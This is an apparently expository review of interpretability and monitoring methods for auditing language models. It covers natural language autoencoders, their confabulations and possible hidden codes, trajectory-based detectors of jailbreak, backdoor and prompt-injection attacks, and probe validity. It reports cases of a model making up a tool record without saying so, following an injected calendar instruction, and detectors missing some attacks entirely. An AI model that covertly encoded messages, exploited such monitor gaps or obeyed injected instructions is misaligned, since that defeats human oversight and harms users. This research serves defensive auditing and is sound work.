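Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, doesn't require the auditor to think of a question. It consists of two language models, both built from copies of the audited model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, or verbalization, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

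The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces its embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates a verbalization of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after layer l, the layer the activation came from. Its input is the verbalization inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its last hidden state into the reconstruction ĥ. An NLA covers one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

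Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Both vectors have length 1, so the error equals 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ) and depends only on their directions. Researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.60 and the NLA's average error was 0.18, the FVE would be 0.70. An average error of 0.18 would mean an average cosine of 0.91 between the original and the reconstruction.

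Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, because the model had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so they began with supervised training. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. For a passage that stopped partway through the name of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, one feature was that the name had to be completed. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so at this stage the verbalizer was learning to reproduce Claude's guesses about the audited model.

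Training then switched from the summaries to reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several candidate texts, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If four candidates have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes texts like the first more likely and texts like the last less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the new texts by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer moves from its initial writing style. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

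The researchers also used five tests with known answers to check whether the verbalizations became more informative. Scores improved for all three models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each verbalization is about 500 tokens long, so verbalizing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts much longer than that.

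### Hidden codes

The loss does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean. The two models could in principle develop a code, such as one where the number of commas signals the language of the input. In early experiments without the supervised start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished NLAs by changing the wording of verbalizations while preserving the meaning, then measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing, shuffling the passages and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow during training. These changes would have destroyed a code based on commas or word order. Cutting the text to two or three sentences caused a large drop, but cutting also removes real content.

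Codes do appear in other settings. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on template stories in which the correct description of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained reconstructor, that dependence mostly disappeared, while the dependence on true wording remained. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a similar swap with two of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor can run the same check on any NLA for which a second reconstructor exists.

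### Confabulation

A verbalization can also be in plain English but false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split verbalizations into claims and compare each with the source text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details such as quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared only once. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims rather than relying on individual statements.

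These checks were possible because the source text was available. Verbalizations about what the model believed or intended are usually more interesting, but an auditor has no such text to check them against.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the verbalizations from Anthropic's four released NLAs is true. One language-model judge saw only the verbalization and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or which of ten passages came next. Another judge checked every claim in the verbalization against the source text.

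| Audited model | Questions about the source answered correctly | Next passage identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column includes claims that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, so a true statement about the model's processing could count as unsupported. Even so, these rates are very high for texts this useful. In one example of a text that was useful despite its errors, the source explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalization correctly conveyed that the sentence was about someone's real name, but gave that name first as "Kristopher Ellis" and later as "Tracy Ellzell".

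Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate for the Claude models. The two groups used different models and judges and counted errors differently, so it is unclear which pattern is typical. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study. Anthropic's researchers had some reason to expect it would, because deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one.

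### Why the reconstruction score misses false claims

Dingeto tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one and measuring the reconstruction again. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. In a control, the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the 2% is a lower bound. But probes trained on the same activations were also only about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject, which suggests that many of the details were never in the activations.

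The initial supervised training probably contributes to this. Claude wrote the summaries with the whole passage in view, and its instructions asked for specific examples from the text. The verbalizer had to imitate these summaries from one vector, so it would have learned to write names and quotations whether or not the vector contained them. Later training does little to discourage a wrong name that doesn't change the reconstruction.

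Denamganaï gives a more general argument. A verbalizer could always write "London" for Paris and "Paris" for London, and its reconstructor could swap them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would get every mention of the two cities wrong. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot establish that the text is true when read as ordinary English. Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction in philosophical terms, arguing that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

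Denamganaï then measured how much a reader can learn from a verbalization. A language model wrote a short true account of a conversation, then made eight false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge tried to rank the true account above the false ones using only a verbalization. The score is the improvement over an uninformed judge, divided by the largest possible improvement. For example, if a judge ranks the true account first in 56% of pairs with a verbalization of the wrong conversation and 61.5% with the right one, the score is 5.5/44, or about 12%. That was the result for Qwen2.5-7B, and Gemma 3 12B reached about 25%. Judges who read the transcript scored 92 to 100%.

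The verbalizations scored much higher when the false accounts came from other conversations, at 58 to 74% for Qwen. A reader can usually tell from a verbalization which conversation the activation came from, but not exactly what happened in it. The alternatives did no better at the harder task. The logit lens scored at most 7%, and an activation oracle scored 19%, although Denamganaï gave the oracle only a generic request to describe the text and used a layer it had not been trained on.

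### Attempts to make verbalizations more accurate

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A verbalization that means "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards text that helps a network remove it. If the noisy vector points northeast, the text "east or west" tells the network that the original pointed east rather than north.

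With this reward, 72% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 84% for an NLA retrained in the usual way. The figures were 61% and 78% for Gemma 3 12B, and 73% and 81% for Apertus 1.5 8B. Usefulness stayed about the same. This is an improvement, but most claims still lacked support.

A more direct approach is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a language-model judge that compared claims with the source text. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For example, the ordinary NLA wrongly described one passage as a Korean club event at a named university, while the NLA trained with the judge described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the judge for only the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate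 without much of this vagueness.

### Tests on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether verbalizations contain information that the audited model can't or won't give when asked. They chose three attributes that help predict text but that an assistant has little reason to mention: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an English essay. They asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or verbalizations of activations from that text. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the verbalizations.

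This is good evidence that activations can contain knowledge a model doesn't use in its answers. But the supervised summaries came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the verbalizer may instead have learned from a stronger model to comment on style and period. The advantage also shrinks for better models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less for a verbalization to add.

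The ordinary NLA for Qwen3-8B uses only layer 24. On six models that concealed a secret word, it named the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had not been trained on earlier layers. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built a version that takes in 28 layers at once. This version was better at finding the secret words and detecting concepts injected at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of earlier positions helped mainly with identifying the period of a book.

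Another way to cover long transcripts is to average activations over a window of tokens and verbalize the average. Whether this works depends on how many tokens the signal spans. The secret word showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows diluted it. In a different test, a tool was broken, and Qwen made up a record without saying so. Signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so detection improved as the window widened, until the window was wider than the passage.

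Longer training did not improve every score. All scores rose during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts, but got worse at identifying the period of a book and the method behind a mathematics answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. Scores for identifying the author's age and whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving. An auditor who picks the version with the highest FVE may therefore get one that is worse at the auditor's task, so tests that resemble the audit are a better basis for choosing.

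### Fine-tuned copies

Auditors often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and training a new NLA for each copy could cost more than the audit. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the four released NLAs, unchanged, to copies trained to play Taboo. There were 20 copies of each model, each with its own secret word. The table gives the average change in FVE compared with the original model:

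| Original model | Prompts about the game | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The drop in FVE for Llama is large, but its NLA started higher and ended about level with the NLA for the original Qwen. All of these copies had only light fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, had changed so much that the original NLA was useless on it. Before relying on an old NLA, an auditor can measure its FVE on the copy, which requires no labels.

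Comparing a fine-tuned copy of a model with the original can reveal what the fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran both models on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and used a verbalizer to put the difference into words. For most of the copies, at least one of four samples named the secret word, often at positions before the user's prompt began. Extra training on such differences helped the verbalizers name words they had not trained on. The rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

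Another test used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and misbehaved more broadly as a result. A language-model agent used each method's output to work out what the training had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18, and a method that needs no training 3.55. An agent that could only chat with the models averaged 1.80. The verbalizations mostly described the genre and format of a text, and the agent tended to mistake this for the effect of the training.

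### Does a verbalizer only rewrite the nearby text?

Much of an activation reflects the words just before it. A verbalizer or oracle could therefore recover those words and infer a plausible model state from them, rather than reading the state itself. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion and think it explains many apparent successes of activation oracles, which are trained largely to predict nearby tokens. If the objection holds, an auditor would learn just as much by giving the transcript to another language model.

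The same suspicion applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizations sometimes quote the input word for word. They note that a verbalization is too short to reproduce a long context, but that quoting the last few words may be enough to score well. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a verbalization, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that took in activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8. Its verbalizations shared runs of 11 consecutive tokens with the source on average, compared with about 3 for the ordinary NLA.

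The best evidence that a verbalizer does more than rewrite the text comes from experiments that change the activations but not the text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to three copies of a model, each concealing a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") that did not appear in the prompts. At positions where the text was the same for all three copies, the verbalizations named the right copy's word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only rewrote the text would have produced the same answers for all three.

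Blasi Núñez and colleagues also verbalized vectors that no text had produced. They combined activations as in the analogy "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of verbalizations named the expected answer, and almost none named the subtracted word. The result held when they kept only the analogies in which verbalizing the activation for the third word alone, here "woman", had never produced the answer.

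Text inversion therefore can't be the whole explanation. But a secret word fine-tuned into a model is a strong and unusual signal, and these experiments don't show how much of an ordinary verbalization goes beyond the text. The NLAs also mentioned "book" often for every Taboo copy, so the copy that was hiding "book" looked like an easy success. An auditor can guard against both problems by verbalizing the same text in a comparison model and by putting the same question to a language model that has only the transcript. A claim that appears only for the suspect model, and that the transcript reader doesn't produce, is much less likely to be a paraphrase.

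## What does a trajectory show that one vector does not?

Most of the probes and verbalizers described so far take one hidden state at a time, even when they later combine the scores. Exceptions include Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which covered every layer, and Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer, which got better at naming secret words when it received 28 layers instead of one. A series of hidden states also has properties that no single state has, such as the size of each step and where the largest change happens. Whether these properties help an auditor more than one well-chosen vector would is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

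### Comparing two runs layer by layer

The most direct way to measure a path is to run a model twice on the same task, once normally and once with something altered, and compare the hidden states at each layer. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, do this with two measures. If c is the clean state and a is the altered state at the same layer, then

cosine distance = 1 − (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

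relative distance = ‖a − c‖ / ‖c‖

Cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Relative distance gives the length of the difference as a fraction of the clean state's length. Here are two layers from a made-up model of width 2:

| Layer | Clean | Altered | Cosine distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
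| Later | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 1.0 | 1.41 |

All four vectors have length 5. At the earlier layer, the dot product of the clean and altered states is 24, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Their difference, (1, −1), has length 1.41, which is 0.28 times the length of the clean state. At the later layer, the dot product is 0, so the cosine distance is 1, and the difference, (1, −7), is 1.41 times as long as the clean state. The alteration therefore had a small effect at first and a large one later.

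When the two states have equal lengths, as here, the relative distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so it adds no information. It does when the length changes. For example, if the altered state were (6, 8), the cosine distance would be 0 but the relative distance would be 1. In Guo and colleagues' data, the two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.96.

### Measuring a path without a second run

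Someone investigating a real incident usually has no clean counterpart to compare with. They can still measure the change between adjacent layers, h(l+1) − h(l), which in most models is everything that one layer added to the residual stream. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that uses these differences. It is based on the idea that the state changes in small, coherent steps during a normal run and makes unusual jumps when the input contains a jailbreak or a backdoor trigger. The jumps come at different depths in different models and for different kinds of misbehavior, so the monitor scores every layer. It combines the scores using a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of scores is from the normal average, relative to how much the scores normally vary together.

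The norm, or length, of the hidden state is another summary. It usually grows with depth as the layers keep adding to the sum, and this growth distorts other measures, such as cosine distance. A late layer can add as long a vector as an early one but barely change the state's direction. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10, the cosine distance between the old and new states is 0.11. If the state has length 100, the same addition gives a distance of only 0.001.

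Step sizes and directions also leave out where the path is. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is the same displacement as moving from (5, 5) to (6, 5), but the next layer receives very different inputs. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) raises this objection to methods that use only motion, and proposes adding the state's position at selected depths. Earlier researchers left out position because they wanted a signal of correctness that would transfer between datasets.

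Models with different numbers of layers need a common depth scale. Guo and colleagues use

u = l / (L − 1)

where L is the number of recorded layers and l counts from zero. Their models have between 25 and 49. Layer 12 of 25 and layer 24 of 49 both have a depth of 0.5. Software can then resample each path at the same set of depths. With 21 evenly spaced points, the second is at 0.05, which in the 25-layer model falls at position 1.2. Linear interpolation would take 80% of layer 1's value and 20% of layer 2's. This lines the paths up for comparison, but two layers at the same relative depth may well do different jobs.

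### Forty attacks on five models

In a September 2026 study, Guo and colleagues examined whether very different attacks leave similar traces. They covered 40 published attacks, five in each of eight categories. The categories include rewording a harmful request, manipulating a model over several turns, placing instructions in outside documents and planting backdoors during training. They used five open models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-20B.

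For every combination of attack and model, the researchers made 500 matched pairs, or 100,000 in all. The two runs in each pair had the same task, but only one included the attack. They recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, before the model wrote anything. They kept failed attacks because selecting only the successful ones would have biased the comparison.

No layer was the best place to look in every model. The cosine distance typically peaked at a depth of 0.46 in Llama and 0.62 in DeepSeek, but between 0.91 and 0.95 in the other three. An auditor who had learned from Llama to look near the middle would therefore miss the largest change in Qwen. The choice of model accounted for 47.0% of the variation in peak depth, and the attack for 40.2%. Standardizing the depths within each model raised the attack's share to 78.6%. Most of that increase is automatic, because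 standardizing removes the model's share and the attack already accounted for about 76% of the remaining variation.

They then tested whether they could identify the kind of attack from a model's depth profile. They reduced each profile to four numbers: the mean distance, the peak distance, the depth of the peak, and the centroid, which is the average depth weighted by distance. If the distances at depths 0, 0.5 and 1 were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the mean would be 0.27, the peak 0.5, its depth 1 and the centroid 0.75. Using two distance measures gave eight numbers per model. They left out one attack at a time, averaged the remaining profiles in each category, and assigned the left-out attack to the category with the nearest average.

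Classifying the attacks by their depth profiles put 82.5% in the right category, against 12.5% for guessing. Using only how often each attack succeeded and how often the model refused gave 85.0%, as did combining these two rates with the profiles. With 40 attacks, the difference between 82.5% and 85.0% is one attack. The depth profiles clearly contain information about the kind of attack, but they didn't improve on the two simple rates. Each profile also averages hundreds of matched pairs, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could classify a single suspicious run this way.

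Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad give another reason for caution about depth profiles. They compared eight exam subjects that mainly test knowledge with eight that mainly test reasoning. Activation probes could tell the groups apart even on subjects left out of training, scoring 0.78 to 0.81 where guessing gives about 0.5. A classifier given only the prompt's text did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best place in the model to read the distinction also changed when they used other sets of tasks. They repeated the search for the best place each time they shuffled the labels, because the best of dozens of layers will often look good by chance.

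### Detecting attacks in a single run

A deployed model has no matched clean run either, so Guo and colleagues built a detector, MechAudit, that needs only one run. It first multiplies each layer's hidden state by a fixed random matrix, which shortens the vector while roughly preserving distances. It resamples the results at 21 depths and adds seven simpler profiles, including the norm and the change between adjacent layers. Then it compares every value f with harmless runs of the same model:

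z = (f − median) / (90th percentile − 10th percentile)

If harmless runs have a median of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5 on some measure, a reading of 4.0 has a normalized score of (4.0 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 4. In a model whose activations are ten times as large, the median would be 20, the spread 5 and the equivalent reading 40, so the score would still be 4.

Two tests use these values. One is a large set of decision trees trained on known attacks, and the other is a Mahalanobis distance from harmless runs, which might catch an attack that resembles none of the known ones. Either test can raise an alert, and each gets half of the permitted false-positive rate. The researchers compared this design with four others on attacks left out of training:

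| Detector | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Caught for the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechAudit, all layers | 81.1% | 0.70% | 50.4% |
| Linear classifier, all layers | 90.7% | 0.47% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, one layer | 32.1% | 0.41% | 4.3% |
| Small neural probes, selected layers | 28.1% | 0.23% | 4.5% |
| Text classifier, no activations | 92.7% | 0.71% | 0.0% |

The two linear detectors provide the most direct comparison between a path and a single vector. The one that used all the layers caught nearly three times as many attacks as the one-layer probe, but this gap probably overstates the advantage of using a path. The one-layer probe is the researchers' own version of another team's method, and it received the shortened vectors instead of full hidden states. Its AUROC of 0.961 was not far below the all-layer classifier's 0.992, so it ranked cases fairly well and did badly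 mainly at the strict threshold.

The text classifier had the best average using only short sequences of words and characters, and no activations, which shows how much of this detection task depends on the wording of the prompts. The argument for MechAudit is that an attacker can choose the method, so the attacks a detector misses matter more than its average. The text classifier caught fewer than half the runs for three of the 40 attacks, and missed at least one attack completely. The all-layer linear classifier caught fewer than half for two attacks, while MechAudit caught at least half the runs for every attack.

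Even that last result is an average over five models. MechAudit caught none of the runs of one backdoor attack on Qwen, and only 4.5% of the runs of another on both Llama and GPT-OSS. Someone attacking a particular model would care about the detection rate for that model, not the average.

With only the simpler profiles, such as norms and step sizes, the decision trees caught 56.9% of attacks, compared with 78.4% when they had the shortened vectors. The false-positive rate also fell, from 0.45% to 0.15%, so part of the drop in detection comes from a stricter threshold. Still, the result supports the objection that how a state moves is a poor substitute for the state itself.

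When the researchers left out an entire category of attack, MechAudit still caught 78.1% of the attacks on a familiar model, with a false-positive rate of 0.66%. When the model was also new and the threshold had been set on other models, MechAudit caught only 5.0%, with a false-positive rate of 0.69%. The AUROC was still 0.915, so attacks tended to score higher than harmless prompts, but very few scored high enough to be distinguished from the highest-scoring harmless ones. Anyone using this method has to collect harmless runs and set thresholds for each model, and repeat this when the serving software changes.

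None of the tests included attackers who adapt to the detector. An alert means only that the prompt contains something like an attack, not that the model will comply. In heavy traffic, even MechAudit's 0.70% false-positive rate would produce enough false alarms to require a second stage.

### Paths across tokens and turns

An auditor can also trace a path through a conversation by recording the state at one layer on each turn. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses the state at the last token of each user message and measures the angle between consecutive steps along the path. The cosine of that angle is near 1 when the state keeps moving in the same direction, near 0 when the new step is at right angles to the last, and near −1 when the state turns back.

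Some measures that sound like properties of a path depend only on its ends. For their detector of attempts to extract private information, Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, define "activation velocity" as the change in the hidden state from one turn to the next. A linear probe with direction w scores each change, and the detector adds up the scores:

w · (h₁ − h₀) + w · (h₂ − h₁) + … + w · (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) = w · (hₜ − h₀)

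When the changes are summed, everything between the first and last states cancels. If a conversation's positions along w are 0, 2, 5 and 4, the changes are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 4. A conversation that went straight from 0 to 4 would get the same score. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the sum doesn't retain the whole path. The sum is in effect a linear probe on the latest state, measured from the conversation's starting point, although training on changes may give the probe a better direction.

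In their comparison on 20-turn conversations, none of the attacks evaded this detector, while 65% evaded the safety model Llama Guard. But both alternatives tested were text-based filters, so the result doesn't show that velocity beats an ordinary probe on the latest turn.

Drift over a conversation can also look more gradual than it is. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how far three open models moved from their usual helpful-assistant character. It projected each reply's activations onto a direction computed as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for many role-played characters. The models stayed close to the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

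Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, though that message itself depends on the earlier conversation. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. On their own, the smooth curves formed by the averages would suggest a slow accumulation. In a separate test, the position after one turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next, at 0.39 to 0.52, so a single position can be a useful warning. The study did not compare detectors, so it remains unclear whether the path would give a better warning.

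Following the activations token by token within a single reply may be useful mainly because the evidence appears late. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that hidden states at the end of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of harmless prompts, then moved toward a harmful region as the model wrote its answer. Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens on average to cross the threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost at once. MechAudit could detect many attacks at the end of the prompt, probably because it was trained on other attacks, whereas TrajGuard's reference regions came from plain harmless and malicious instructions.

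TrajGuard averages its scores over eight layers and eight tokens, and pauses generation only after three high scores in a row. A language model then checks the text to determine whether generation should stop. Without this check, the false-positive rate was 18.4% instead of 1.0%. Liu and colleagues compared TrajGuard with other defenses, but not with a single-position probe.

For AI agents, the natural unit of a trajectory is a step of the task. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes linear probes that classify an agent's state at each step as leading to success or failure. An auditor can search the series of classifications for the point where a run went wrong, though each classification still comes from one vector.

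In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) directly compared probing one position with probing many. They ran probes at every token while seven reasoning models worked through a request, to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. A probe on the last token alone had an average AUROC of 0.720. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised this to 0.913, and taking the maximum of each internal feature instead raised it to 0.925. The single-token readings were unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

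Pooling ignores the order of the tokens, so this gain doesn't depend on the shape of the path. To test whether the shape helps, the researchers trained a second classifier on features such as the trend of the probe's scores, their variability and their final level. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the pooled probe's AUROC was below 0.70, these features added 0.217 on average. They added little where the pooled probe was already strong.

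In one extreme case, a probe for Gemma 4 12B scored 0.307 on an unfamiliar dataset, which is worse than guessing. The second classifier scored 0.802 without any labels from that dataset and 0.933 with them. The features were less reliable in mathematics, where the task was to predict which answers were wrong. For the five Qwen and Llama models, a classifier trained on one mathematics dataset gave no improvement on the other.

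Auditors would most want this help when harmless-looking reasoning precedes a harmful answer. The pooled probe and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of these cases at a 5% false-positive rate, but there were too few examples to show a significant difference between them.

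## Do these readings show what the model is doing?

When a probe flags an agent's hidden state shortly before the agent emails a customer list to a stranger, an auditor might draw any of three conclusions. The first is about presence: the activation contains certain information, such as the fact that an attacker's instructions are in the prompt. The second is about use: the model's later computation depends on that information. The third is about prediction: the reading predicts what the model will do next. None of these implies the others. For example, a hidden state may contain the language of the prompt even when the answer is a number that would be the same in any language. A probe may also predict bad behavior by detecting a topic that often precedes it, without detecting a cause.

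### Control tasks

High accuracy seems to show presence, but a flexible probe can do much of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their probes labeled each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random label from 1 to 45 and kept it throughout, so "ran" might always be 12 and "dog" always 31. Grammar is no help with these labels. A probe can learn them only by memorizing one for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

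| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally good at the real task, but the large MLP could memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were clearly more selective.

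Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, so that any success in learning them is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Each control label depends on the word, and activations contain the word's identity, so a high control score may partly reflect how easy the words are to tell apart. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes than as a pass-fail threshold.

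An auditor can check whether a probe could rely on prompt templates by giving each template a random label and retraining the probe. If the retrained probe does well on new prompts from the same templates, it can distinguish the templates, and the original probe may have done so on the real task too.

### Text baselines

A probe can pass this test even if it detects only what is already visible in the text. The usual check is to train a second classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version, called TF-IDF. It counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, so "the" gets little weight and "password" gets a lot. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. This is the same kind of classifier as a logistic probe, with word counts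 in place of activations.

Such baselines can be hard to beat. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that they did well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when the same distinctive keywords appeared in the training and test data. The baselines did much worse when the researchers held those keywords out. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied decisions about whether to intervene, probes were only modestly better than a text baseline before the model reasoned, but substantially better afterward. But that baseline used only the prompt, and a classifier also given the written reasoning might have matched the probes.

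Activation probes also clearly outperform text baselines in some cases. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), probes for a safety classifier's mistakes caught 29 to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset. A text baseline caught 7 to 56%, and was at least 21 percentage points behind in all six combinations.

If the text baseline does equally well, the auditor didn't need the activations to find the information, though they may still contain it. An unhelpful verbalization doesn't show that information is absent from an activation. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could recover information about a hint from an activation, while the text from NLAs, an activation oracle and the logit lens contained nothing a monitor could use.

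### Exposure and commitment

Attacks on AI agents show why the choice of training examples matters as much as the baseline. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. Exposure means these instructions are in the model's context, and commitment means the model acts on them. A detector of exposure raises an alert on every attack, even those the agent ignores.

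*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) measured the two separately in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. In one case, the user asked for the date of the next yoga class, and a calendar entry told the agent to send an email first, which Qwen did. The main experiment had 280 cases: 40 with no attack, 99 in which Qwen ignored the attack, and 141 in which its next tool call used a tool the attacker wanted. The tool call was always the third step, so a monitor could give at most two steps' warning.

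Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, on the 141 unsafe cases against all the others. It ranked exposure to an attack perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 for telling ignored attacks from clean cases. Its AUROC for telling unsafe cases from ignored attacks was only 0.629, or 0.672 using only the steps before the tool call. The probe flagged all 141 unsafe cases in advance, but also all 99 ignored attacks and 18 of the 40 clean cases.

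A mean-difference probe on made-up data shows how this can happen. The first coordinate averages 10 for exposed cases and 0 for clean ones, and the second is 1 if the model will comply and 0 otherwise. The unsafe cases average (10, 1). The others average about (7.1, 0), because 99 of the 139 are exposed. The difference is (2.9, 1), so exposure dominates the direction. An ignored attack at (11, 0) scores 31.9, while an unsafe case at (10, 1) scores only 30. If the training data contains only exposed cases, the difference is (0, 1) and the probe ranks these two cases correctly.

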